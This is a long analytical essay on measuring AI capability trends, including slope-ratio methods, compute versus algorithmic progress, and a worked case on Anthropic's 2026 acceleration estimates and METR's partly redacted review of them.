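In November 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist broke down the real ECI record in this way in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. According to nostalgebraist, the industry frontier sped up roughly twofold in 2024 because OpenAI's models accelerated, overtook the others and for a time made up nearly all of the frontier. Epoch AI's table is consistent with OpenAI's dominance of the frontier, since OpenAI made four of the first five reasoning models to set a record.

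Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024. Their trend broke in late 2025, where nostalgebraist sees much the same pattern, a sudden increase of about twofold with a fairly straight line on either side. The break appears in the public ECI, so it does not depend on Anthropic's own index or on unreleased models. Anthropic's models had been improving a little faster than OpenAI's before either break and were again improving faster after both, so Anthropic caught up and took the lead.

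The simpler reading of the breaks at OpenAI and Anthropic is that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning caused both, and that Anthropic got there a year or so later. Many people instead attribute Anthropic's break to coding agents, AI systems that now do much of the programming in AI research. Nobody offered that explanation for OpenAI's break in 2024, when agents were not good enough. If the industry had sped up once because of reinforcement learning and again because of agents, we would expect some developer to be moving at four times its original pace, but nostalgebraist finds only one doubling per developer.

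Figures that Anthropic published in December 2026 support the part about OpenAI. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) compares Anthropic's index with pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Reinforcement learning comes later, so it does not affect this loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss (0.904, 0.904 and 0.902) but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on the index. OpenAI gained 22 points in less than a year with hardly any improvement in the base model, and later training is the natural explanation.

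The same figures weaken the argument about Anthropic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its successor and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, and they scored 130, 133 and 140. Anthropic had therefore already gained 10 points in eight months from something other than a better base model, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, could reason at length before answering. Anthropic's trend broke only about eight months later. The argument still holds if the late change was reinforcement learning on a much larger scale, but outsiders can't check this because Anthropic does not publish how much of it each model received.

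OpenAI may also have had a second break. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5 and tested on a fixed sample of its own code. The logarithm of perplexity, a form of pretraining loss, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They excluded OpenAI's internal model from the fit. The late arrival of reasoning cannot explain a change in pretraining. What the change means for capability is less clear. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876, much lower than o3's, but scored only 137 on the index, so a steep fall in loss need not bring a steep rise in score.

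The equal estimated size of the two breaks is weak evidence for a shared cause. Epoch AI's range for the 2024 slope ratio was 1.3 to 3.1, and METR's for Anthropic is 1.5 to 2.8. These ranges are wide enough that the true ratios could be 1.5 and 2.7, which are too different to suggest a single event.

METR's account overlaps with nostalgebraist's more than the dispute suggests. METR credits AI with most of the pace in October 2026, but not in late 2025, when the trend broke. It does say, in a passage that thezvi reproduces, that it is confident the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. According to dprkay, at least one Anthropic researcher quoted in the report preferred an explanation unrelated to AI, but Anthropic redacted it. The 2024 break also supports nostalgebraist's account. OpenAI kept up its faster pace for well over a year without much help from agents,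 which shows that a lasting increase in slope does not need AI-driven research.

*Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026) uses OpenAI as a comparison more directly. OpenAI's researchers had increased their use of AI about tenfold since July 2026, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Grendel1209 argues that if AI had doubled Anthropic's speed, OpenAI should also show a large gain, since its models are nearly as good, unless it is pursuing a quite different strategy. This is a fair test if it compares OpenAI's own growth before and after. The gap between the two companies can't show whether AI sped them up, because it would be about the same if AI had sped up both or neither.

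If Anthropic's growth sped up only because it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning late, that growth should settle at the new rate, as OpenAI's did. If it sped up because AI is doing more and more of the research, growth should keep speeding up, and it should also speed up at other developers with comparable AI. dprkay's reading of METR's chart fits the second explanation somewhat better, with growth at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reaching about twice the old rate only recently. But this reading is based on models from a few months, which are too few to distinguish 1.5 from 2 with any confidence.

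### Four checks

The most direct way to keep the trend from absorbing a change is to fit it only to models from before the suspected change. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a line to its eight frontier models up to Claude Opus 4.6, which gave a slope of 13.6 points a year, and extended it to later models. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above the line and Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above. If Mythos Preview had been included in the fit as the last of nine evenly spaced models, it would have been only 3.6 points above the line.

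A frozen line's forecasts get less accurate with time, because the effect of any error in its slope grows. With eight models over two years and 2 points of scatter, the forecast for a model released a year later has an error of about 3 points. That is accurate enough to detect a doubling of growth from 15 to 30 points a year, which would put the model 15 points above the line, but not to detect a 20% increase.

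The analyst should also refit the trend with whole cohorts or families of models removed. dprkay redrew METR's chart this way with the help of Claude Opus 5.5. The slope ratio fell to 1.63 when the fit allowed a jump as well as a change of slope at the start of the Mythos family, Anthropic's largest models. Starting the new slope ten weeks later made the ratio 1.69. The acceleration remained when the Mythos models were removed. The recent Opus models alone rose at almost 35 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line.

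dprkay suggests a reason for caution about treating this as the strong independent confirmation it looks like. Anthropic can train its smaller models on the output of the Mythos models, so even with the Mythos models left out of the fit, the Opus line may partly show the smaller models catching up to them. The two lines would soon cross if both continued, which suggests that at least one of the slopes is temporary.

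An analyst can use false breakpoints to check how easily the method finds a change where there was none. This means dropping the models from after the real breakpoint, pretending that the change came earlier, and repeating the calculation. For the six invented models at the start, a breakpoint at E gave a slope ratio of 2.2. If we drop F and pretend that growth changed at C, growth goes from 10 to 11 points a year, a ratio of only 1.1, which is mildly reassuring. But with eight earlier models and at least three on each side of the line, there are only three false dates to try, so the real date would give the largest of the four ratios one time in four by chance.

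The analyst can take more false dates from other developers' records, but has to choose them with care. OpenAI's record includes the 2024 change, so using it to estimate how often a twofold break appears by chance might lead the analyst to conclude that such breaks are common noise.

The remaining check is the most informative, and I would expect most disputes about absorption to be shorter if analysts ran it first.

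In a recovery test, the analyst adds an artificial acceleration of known size to real scores from a steady period, runs the whole method, and sees how much of it comes back. Meer and West's simulation did this for state trends. As an example, take a developer with a new model every three months for two years and add 15 points a year to its growth from the middle of the record. After a year its newest model is 15 points above the old trend. Without noise, the methods in this section recover the following:

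| Method | Recovered, of 15 |
|---|---|
| Two lines, breakpoint at the right date | 15 |
| Two lines, breakpoint six months late | 10.7 |
| Comparison with three developers that did not change | 15 |
| Common trend for all four developers, including this one | 11.3 |
| The same common trend, with the 15 points added to all four | 0 |
| One line through everything, residual of the newest model | 3.3 |

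The analyst then repeats the test with random errors of a realistic size. With 2 points of scatter, estimates from the method in the top row would typically be about 4 points a year above or below 15. The test also needs runs with nothing added, because a method that always gives 10 points a year is no better than one that always gives zero.

Adding an artificial gain to the finished index skips the stage at which the gain can be absorbed into the estimates of benchmark difficulty. A stricter test uses the formula that links capability to scores to raise the models' scores on individual benchmarks, then rebuilds the index from those scores. The gain must also be applied to every model that the suspected cause could have affected. If AI assistance might have helped all developers, a test that speeds up only one of them will make the common trend look more reliable than it is.

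If a method recovers 71% of an artificial acceleration, dividing its estimate by 0.71 corrects the estimate only if the real acceleration has the same shape and date as the artificial one. If the method recovers none of the artificial acceleration, no such correction is possible, and a finding of "no change" is not evidence about whether growth accelerated.

### When a common trend is the right tool

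Sometimes the analyst wants to remove the shared part of a change. Suppose a test's publisher changes the scoring in March, which adds 5 points to the score of every model tested from then on. One developer's new models then score 12 points above its old trend, while every other developer's score 5 points above theirs. A date effect estimated from the other developers removes the 5 points due to the scoring change and correctly leaves the first developer's own gain of 7.

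This works if the change in the tests affected all the models equally and the other developers had not really sped up. The first condition can fail. METR's larger set of tasks lowered its estimates for GPT-4 and raised the one for GPT-5, so no single constant could correct both. The second condition is harder to defend in 2026, because developers use similar AI tools and learn from each other's methods.

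Old models are a better comparison group than other developers. A model whose weights have not changed since 2024 cannot have become more capable, so if it scores higher on the new version of a test, the rise comes from the change in the test. Running several old models of different strengths on both versions shows how large the shift is and whether it varies with ability. The analyst can subtract this shift from the new models' scores and then compare each developer's new models with its earlier ones, without assuming that other developers made no progress.

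## Predicting a model's expected score from others of its period

The best way to measure how much a bigger training run or a new method adds to a model's score is to compare the model with others trained at about the same time. Such a cohort shows little about growth, but because its members share a date, the passage of time can't explain the differences between them. If one model had ten times as much training compute (the arithmetic operations used to train it) and the cohort is otherwise alike, the gap in scores shows how much the extra compute added.

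The analyst can also calculate a model's expected score by fitting the comparable models' scores against their compute and taking the fitted value at that model's compute. The difference between the actual and expected scores estimates the effect of whatever sets the model apart. As with date effects, an influence that all the models share doesn't show up in this difference, because it raises the expected score too.

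### When every new model is both later and larger

Over longer periods, an analyst needs to separate two sources of growth:

index = a + c × log₁₀(compute) + g × years

Here c is the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute adds, and g is the yearly gain at equal compute, from better methods and data. Imagine a developer that trains one model a year, always with ten times the compute of the last, and gains 17 points each time. Its scores fit all of these explanations perfectly:

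| Points per tenfold compute (c) | Points a year at equal compute (g) | Next year's gain if compute rises tenfold | Next year's gain if compute stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| 8 | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| 0 | 17 | 17 | 17 |

Ten more models on the same schedule would not help determine which row is right, because date and compute would still rise together. The forecasts differ only once the developer runs short of money or chips, which is when people would most want to know which one to trust.

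Real developers are often only slightly less regular. If the correlation between date and the logarithm of compute is 0.98, the standard error of g is five times what it would be if the two were uncorrelated. For eight models over two years with 2 points of scatter, it rises from 1.1 points a year to 5.4. Ho and colleagues describe this correlation as a common problem in measuring algorithmic progress, the fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance.

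To separate c from g, the analyst needs newer models that are no larger than older ones, or models of different sizes from the same period. The small, cheap models that analysts leave out of a frontier trend can therefore be useful.

### A gain at equal compute

Suppose three models finish training at the same time, using the same method. With 10²⁵, 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations, they score 130, 138 and 146, so each tenfold increase in compute adds 8 points. A year later, a new model trained with 10²⁶ operations scores 147. Its expected score under the old method was 138, so the 9 extra points came from something other than compute.

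The old method would have needed 10^(9/8), or about 13 times, as much compute to reach a score of 147. If the developer's largest model next year uses 10²⁸ operations and the 9-point gain holds at that size, that model should score 163, which is 17 points more than this year's largest model. Compute would account for 8 of those points and everything else for the other 9.

With errors of 2 points per score, the 9-point gain has a standard error of 2.3 points, and any error the first cohort shares adds to that. The compute equivalent is less certain because it also depends on c, which has an error of 1.4 points per tenfold increase in compute. One standard error either way changes the 13-fold saving to 9-fold or 23-fold. The comparison works best when the new model's compute is within the range of the older models. If the new model had used 10²⁸ operations, the analyst would have had to extend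 the old line to a size at which nobody had tried the old method, and the gain's standard error would have been 3.7 points.

The gain may also depend on size. If a new method adds 6 points at 10²⁵ operations, 9 at 10²⁶ and 12 at 10²⁷, it has raised c from 8 to 11, and no single figure describes the gain at equal compute. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and say they lacked the data to test for it.

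They made the same calculation with real models. They took c from three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with four models trained on one recipe, and attributed to algorithms whatever growth compute could not explain. Converted to ECI points, their results were:

| Family used for c | Points per tenfold compute | Points a year at equal compute | Yearly fall in compute needed for a given level |
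|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 10 | 7 | 5-fold |
| LLaMA 2 | 11 | 6 | 4-fold |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 7 | 10 | 20-fold |

The calculation attributes more of the industry's growth to algorithms when a family gained less from compute. Averaging c over the families gives a sixfold fall per year and a gain of about 7 points a year at equal compute, roughly half of the frontier's growth. But the plausible range for the fall is from none to 50-fold. The researchers were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but kept it because they had no strong reason to drop it. So 12 models, all from one company, largely determine how the industry's growth divides between compute and algorithms.

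### Pooling many families

Few developers release more than a handful of model sizes trained the same way. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, gave the number as three to five and tried to get around this limit by pooling 77 openly available models from 21 families. They estimated training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens (a token is a word or part of one). For the smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, this gives 8.4 × 10²² operations.

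Ruan's team then looked for combinations of eight common benchmarks that could measure general capability. One combination accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models, and three together accounted for about 97%. Within each family, scores on the main combination rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. The families differed in how efficiently they turned compute into capability, so the team expressed each model's ability as the compute that Llama 2 would have needed to match it. The 13-fold figure in the invented example is the same kind of number.

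When fitted to 47 weaker models, the method predicted well how 30 stronger ones would do on tasks that people had thought unpredictable. Ruan and colleagues also published forecasts in May 2024, which did well when they checked them that September against 20 newly released models. Fitting the method to 12 models worked almost as well as using all 47, provided the 12 came from well-chosen families. Random selections of models did considerably worse, so the variety of the models mattered as well as their number.

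These forecasts start from a model's scores on simple benchmarks, so they can't show whether its general ability is unusually high for its date. If a new technique makes a model better at everything, its expected score on a harder test rises along with its simple scores, and the model still performs as predicted. The forecasts can show that a model is unusually good at agentic tasks for its general ability.

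### How many models a compute trend needs

Inside a company, researchers predict a large model from smaller ones with a scaling law, usually of the form

loss = E + A / (parameters)^α + B / (training tokens)^β

where loss is the pretraining loss and E, A, B, α and β are constants to estimate. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, collected training records for 485 models and fitted more than 1,000 such laws, each time hiding the largest models in a family and predicting them from the rest.

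The best predictions of a model's loss were typically off by about 4%. That is close to the best possible accuracy, since retraining the same model from a different random start can change the loss by up to 3.5%. For comparison, doubling the training data of one set of small models cut their loss by roughly 4%. A single outlier could ruin a fit, so several small models sometimes gave a better forecast than one large model.

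A single model was occasionally enough. Choshen and colleagues borrowed the constants for model size from another family's law and estimated only the remaining ones from the new model. For the OLMo family, records from models with 1 billion parameters predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 1%. For Meta's OPT family, the same method's prediction for the 175-billion-parameter model was off by 37% when starting from 8.7 billion parameters and by 15% when starting from 30 billion. In the invented example, an analyst can borrow the 8 points per tenfold from one developer and use one model to set the height of another developer's line, but should not extend that line far.

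They also found that measurements taken partway through training greatly improved the fit, and that the final loss was usually predictable about a third of the way through. Outsiders almost never see such measurements for frontier models.

Later work has mostly refined the practice. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling-law research, includes a checklist covering how many models the researchers trained, at which sizes, and how they counted parameters and compute. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026), which cites Choshen's advice about random starts, trained every model five times and averaged the predictions, which is practical for small models but not at the frontier.

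None of this applies directly to a capability index, because models with nearly equal pretraining loss, such as GPT-4o and o3, can have very different scores on it.

### When equal compute is not equal

The most common way to make a good small model is distillation, in which developers train it on the output of a larger one. The small model's own training run may use little compute, but it depends on the larger run that produced its teacher. Whether to count the teacher's compute depends on the question. Estimates of how little compute a newcomer would need to match last year's best model should leave it out, since the teacher already exists. But when the question is how far methods have improved at the frontier, a distilled model trained with 10²⁵ operations should not be treated as equivalent to other models trained with that much compute.

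Distilled models can also distort the scores expected of larger ones. Suppose the smallest model in the invented cohort had been distilled from the largest and scored 138 instead of 130. The three scores would then be 138, 138 and 146, and the fitted gain would drop from 8 points per tenfold to 4. A model trained with 10²⁸ operations by the cohort's original method should still score 154, but the flatter line predicts 149. The model would therefore appear to be 5 points better than expected for its period, even though its higher score comes entirely from its size.

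Reinforcement learning causes a different problem because published compute estimates often cover only pretraining, which was reasonable when later stages used little compute. If two models each use 10²⁶ operations in pretraining and one then gets another 10²⁶ of reinforcement learning, anyone comparing them by pretraining compute would treat them as equals and attribute the second model's lead to better methods. Reasoning models also use more compute to answer each question, so part of their advantage comes from compute that the developer moved from training to use.

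The developers of most leading commercial models don't publish the compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. At 8 points per tenfold increase in compute, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of three shifts a model's expected score by almost 4 points, as much as a quarter of the frontier's yearly growth.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Newer models may also look better at equal compute because their developers prepared them for the kind of question in the tests. For example, a developer that knows people will judge its model on school maths can train it on many worked maths problems without including any of the test questions.

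Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, dealt with this by giving old and new models the same extra training on material relevant to the test, then testing them again. Much of the newer models' apparent advantage at equal compute disappeared.

Suppose an old model scores 50% on a maths test and a new one with the same compute scores 62%. After identical preparation, they score 63% and 65%. The gap shrinks from 12 percentage points to 2, so 10 points came from the new model's head start in practising the task, and only 2 came from anything that would carry over to a test neither had practised for.

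How much to subtract depends on what the analyst means by progress. Learning to solve maths problems gives a model a real skill that benefits users. But an index is meant to measure general ability, and the gap between models after equal preparation is a better guide to that. Preparing models equally requires access to their weights, or at least permission to train them further, so outsiders can seldom do it with closed frontier models.

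### How fast does the rest of the field catch up?

An estimate from December 2025 held capability fixed, rather than compute, and measured how fast the compute needed to reach it fell. It combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis produces by averaging ten benchmarks. For each five-point step on the index, the analyst selected the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model and fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute.

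The median line fell 16-fold a year. A weighted average, with weights the analyst chose by judgment, fell almost 60-fold. An older, widely cited figure, based on pretraining up to 2023, was threefold.

Among the levels that counted towards the average, the yearly fall in required compute ranged from 9-fold to about 30,000-fold. The steepest line was based on six models released within seven months. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach the level for that line, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute, by Epoch AI's estimates. The gap arose because xAI had used a great deal of compute for the result it got, not because training had become several times more efficient in a week.

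The analyst checked for such outliers by removing one model at a time, working out again which models set efficiency records, and refitting the line. At some levels, such as level 30, the yearly fall changed little, staying between 14-fold and 26-fold. At level 40 it ranged from 9-fold to 17,000-fold, and at level 10, which had only three models, from 1.2-fold to 10-million-fold. The analyst concluded that outliers were not the main reason for the high rates, since the low end of the range was often still well above threefold.

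A critic in the comments objected that Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model were driving the result because their developers had used compute to make up for inefficient methods. When the analyst removed both, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, the median stayed at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the claim. But the critic still thought it mattered that what was effectively one model could shift the average so much, and that the method was unreliable because its results spanned so many orders of magnitude. The analyst replied that the spread cast doubt on the exact number but not on the conclusion that catch-up was much faster than threefold.

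The analyst and the critic agreed on several sources of upward bias. Later models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks, and more of them are reasoning models, but the estimate ignores the compute needed to run them. Their forecasts were also close to each other. A Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, had scored 65.9 in September 2025 with about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. The analyst predicted that a year later, the model reaching 65 with the least compute would use 20 times less, and the critic predicted about 13 times less.

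Scores from today's index can't be used to settle that question, because the scale has evidently changed. In Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), two of the leading models of September 2026 score 53 each, less than DeepSeek's model scored a year earlier.

The catch-up rate is too high to use as the value of g for the frontier. At 8 points per tenfold increase in compute, a 60-fold saving would be worth 14 points a year at equal compute. That is the frontier's entire growth rate, so it would leave no growth to attribute to the extra compute that developers have kept buying. The catch-up rate is probably higher because followers, unlike leaders, can distil existing models, copy methods that others have published, and work towards a goal that they know someone has reached.

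### Google's explanation for Gemini 4 Argon

Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend on Google's internal index of its Gemini models, which is built on 92 tests. In October 2026 the company attributed this to more investment and computing power, not to AI speeding up the research. The relevant finding in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is headed "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". According to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), a Russian news article about the report, the index rose by 0.091 points a month before 1 April 2026 and by 0.118 a month afterwards, but the difference was not statistically significant.

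The two rates give a slope ratio of 1.3. A non-significant result is compatible with steady growth, but it may also be compatible with substantial acceleration. If the ratio's standard error were 0.4, about what a few months of models from one developer would give, the 95% range would be 0.5 to 2.1.

The compute explanation is plausible. Artificial Analysis described Argon as Google's first proprietary model above its small, fast Flash class in more than seven months, and scored it 12 points higher than the latest Flash model. If Flash models made up most of the recent trend, a much larger model would score above the trend even if methods had improved at the usual pace. However, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said the same month that Gemini models were already helping to create their successors, and cited the Flash models released before Argon as evidence.

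Google could test its explanation by publishing how much compute Argon used relative to earlier Gemini models, including compute for reinforcement learning and any teacher models. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute adds 8 points and Argon scored 6 points above the trend. To explain the gap by compute alone, Argon would have needed 5.6 times as much as a model on the trend. If it had used only twice as much, compute would account for 2.4 points and something else for the other 3.6.

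A more direct test would be to train a smaller model with Argon's methods and the previous generation's compute, without distilling it from Argon. If compute were the only thing that had changed between the generations, this model would score what the old trend predicts. Google may already have suitable data, since developers usually train a series of small models before a large one. Successive Flash models could be a rougher substitute, provided they used similar amounts of compute and were not distilled from larger models.

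Google's next few large models will also provide evidence. If compute made a single large jump, their scores should stay above the old trend but rise at the same rate. If compute keeps growing faster than before, the index should also rise faster, but the gain at equal compute should not increase. Only an increase in that gain would suggest that research had sped up.

"More compute" can also mean several things. Researchers use compute to run experiments as well as to train the final model, and more experiments lead to better methods, which improve the results from a given amount of compute. Some compute now goes to running AI models that do research work. Vihan Jain, who leads work on AI self-improvement at Google DeepMind, described a shift in which the team responsible for later-stage training asks for a quota of Argon use instead of raw chips. The company would count gains from that use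 as coming from compute, while others would attribute them to AI-driven research.

The same ambiguity affects the dispute about Anthropic's acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. *The Real World vs the Graphs*, by Naam, summarizes an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, which found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Both claims could be right if most of the extra money went on experiments, staff and running AI models.

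## A worked case: Anthropic's growth rate in 2026

When METR published its assessment in November 2026, Anthropic had been estimating its own slope ratio for seven months. Its estimates ranged from 1.5 to more than 4, and much of that variation came from adding one or two models or moving a breakpoint.

### The index and the threshold

Anthropic can use AECI to score models it never releases, because the index is based partly on the company's own tests. But few of the index's scores are public, so outsiders can't rebuild it. The small overlap with public data also leaves few linking benchmarks to use when a test saturates, and Bot Mutiny reports that METR found Anthropic's benchmarks increasingly saturated.

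A slope ratio of 2 matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules on which safeguards it needs as its models improve, sets a threshold at doubled progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarizes the version in force since July. Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the speedup, as opposed to extra compute or other inputs. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic plans by that point to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

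The "fastest sustained rate" is an awkward baseline because the fastest stretch of a noisy record is usually fastest partly by luck. With four models over nine months and 2 points of scatter, the standard error of the growth rate is 3.6 points a year, so ordinary growth at 15 points a year could easily look like 18. Doubling the inflated figure sets the bar at 36 instead of 30. METR avoided this problem by using the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, but this means its ratio is not quite the one in the policy.

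### April: one model and three breakpoints

Anthropic's first estimates came with Claude Mythos Preview. Of the three breakpoints it tried, one gave a slope ratio of 1.86 and another 4.28. A simple calculation shows how one new model can produce both. Suppose the later line starts on the old trend at the breakpoint and ends at the new model. Then

slope ratio = 1 + (points above the old trend) / (baseline growth rate × years since the breakpoint)

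Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above a trend of 13.6 points a year. The ratio is 1.85 if the later line starts six months before Mythos Preview, and about 4.2 if it starts seven weeks before. So nearly the whole range can come from spreading the same 5.8 points over a longer or shorter time. Neither ratio is much evidence of how long the faster growth will last.

The 5.8-point gap is itself uncertain. With eight earlier models spread over two years and 2 points of scatter, a forecast for a model two months later has a standard error of about 2.5 points. Mythos Preview was therefore 2.3 standard errors above the forecast, slightly too few for statistical significance at the usual 5% level when the trend is fitted to so few models.

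Claude Opus 4.7 came out soon afterwards and was only 1.0 point above the same line, which Anthropic considered within the normal error. It was not included in the slope ratio because Anthropic's calculation uses only frontier models, and Mythos Preview had already come out with a higher score.

The order of release therefore affected the estimate. If Opus 4.7 had come out a week before Mythos Preview and had beaten Opus 4.6, it would have counted toward the estimate. A line starting on the old trend six months earlier would then have passed between the two models, 3.4 points above the trend, giving a ratio of 1.5 instead of 1.85.

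Opus 4.7 did not count towards the ratio, but it provides some evidence about the cause. Opus had been Anthropic's largest class of model before Mythos, and in April Opus 4.7 was still close to the old trend. This suggests a one-off gain from a larger model more than a general speedup in methods. It is only weak evidence against a speedup caused by Mythos Preview itself, because Anthropic had hardly had time to use that model to build Opus 4.7.

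### June to September: four more statements

In its June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. Growth could still have doubled for a few months, or for reasons other than AI, without contradicting this.

Anthropic's August Risk Report covered February to July. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic believed AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as without AI. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research "low". According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it was noticeably less confident in that rating than before because its best tests of research tasks had saturated.

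Anthropic was even less certain in the private report it showed METR. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

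METR was right about the wording. On a baseline of 13.6 points a year, the difference between 1.97 times and 2 times is less than half a point a year, which is far too small to measure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

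The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which thezvi dates to six weeks before METR's report, gave the next estimate, a speedup of at least 1.5. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models, gave a speedup of about 1.7.

The April figures compare growth with its earlier rate, while the August statement compares research done with AI to the same research done without it. These comparisons give the same answer only if growth without AI would have continued at exactly the old rate, so it would be a mistake to read the statements as a consistent series of measurements.

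### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR worked on its assessment from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free access to its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

Anthropic gave METR internal benchmark scores, sample tasks, figures for training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcount, staff surveys and about 15 interviews, according to passages thezvi reproduces. But Brinsa reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it did not rerun the tests. A mistake in how Anthropic ran or graded the newest models' tests would carry over into METR's estimate unless it showed up in the records.

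Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report. METR writes that it could freely share its main conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Bot Mutiny lists the redacted material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

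The redactions weaken the argument about cause much more than the measurement of growth. METR published a chart of AECI scores that includes the unreleased models, and outsiders have already refitted the data. They can't check most of METR's reasons for crediting AI, because Anthropic removed them. The hidden evidence appears to have changed minds, which is an indirect sign that it was persuasive. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Even so, METR's staff did not all agree on the final estimate.

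METR also disclosed some weaknesses in the process. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR added that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. None of this affects the slope directly, but readers have to rely on METR's judgment for most of the explanation.

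### From 1.7 to 1.9

The main change from Anthropic's last estimate was the addition of newer internal models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 according to The Indian Express. METR summarized the result by equating progress in the year to October 2026 with progress in the previous two years, in a passage quoted by Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

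Unreleased models have no release date, so Brinsa reports that METR used the day they became available to most Anthropic employees. This is sensible if METR dated the public models the same way. If it instead used the public models' release dates, and those came two months after staff got access, a gain of 29 points over twelve months would look like a gain over ten months, or 35 points a year. There is some evidence that METR dated both groups the same way, because two unreleased models on the chart share their dates with public ones, which would otherwise be an odd coincidence.

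METR's later trend rises by about 29 points a year, according to dprkay, so the ratio of 1.9 implies a baseline of a little over 15. Anthropic's April line had a slope of 13.6. The two baselines cover different periods and may come from different versions of the index, so an analyst should not mix them. Still, dividing 29 by 13.6 gives 2.1, which shows how sensitive the threshold is to the choice of baseline.

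The 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 extends well above and below the threshold of 2. If the interval is read as a range of plausible values, with 1.9 as the central estimate, there is about a 40% chance that the ratio exceeds 2. The actual uncertainty is greater, because the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and not, according to Brinsa, the choice of which models to include.

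### A wider range from one assumption

METR also varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Lorica (2026) gives the same range in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

The assumed spread of test difficulties can greatly affect the ratings when few scores are informative. The newest models get nearly everything right on many older tests, so their ratings depend heavily on the hardest tests, which almost no earlier model could do. If the analyst assumes that difficulties lie close together, the hardest tests are estimated to be less difficult, which lowers the newest models' ratings. Allowing a wide spread can make both estimates much higher.

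If the whole range came from the newest models' ratings, those ratings would have to be 12 points lower than in METR's main analysis to give a ratio of 1.1, and 15 points higher to give 2.9. Either shift is close to a full year of growth at the old pace. An assumption about tests can therefore matter more than the ordinary scatter between models, and adding more models that took the same tests would not resolve the uncertainty it creates.

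Two kinds of data would narrow the range. Anthropic could run older models on the newest tests, hoping that some get at least a few questions right. It could also add tests of intermediate difficulty that models from both 2025 and 2026 can partly do. Neither requires training a new model, because the old Claude models still exist.

### When the fit includes every developer

METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offered two possible explanations for this large drop. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

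If the first reading is right, Anthropic was already growing faster before October 2025 than AECI showed, and 1.4 is closer to the true ratio. But this would require a large correction to the baseline. If the estimate of later growth remains 29 points a year, a ratio of 1.4 requires a baseline of almost 21 points a year instead of 15. Claude models would then have gained about 33 points between March 2024 and October 2025, instead of 24.

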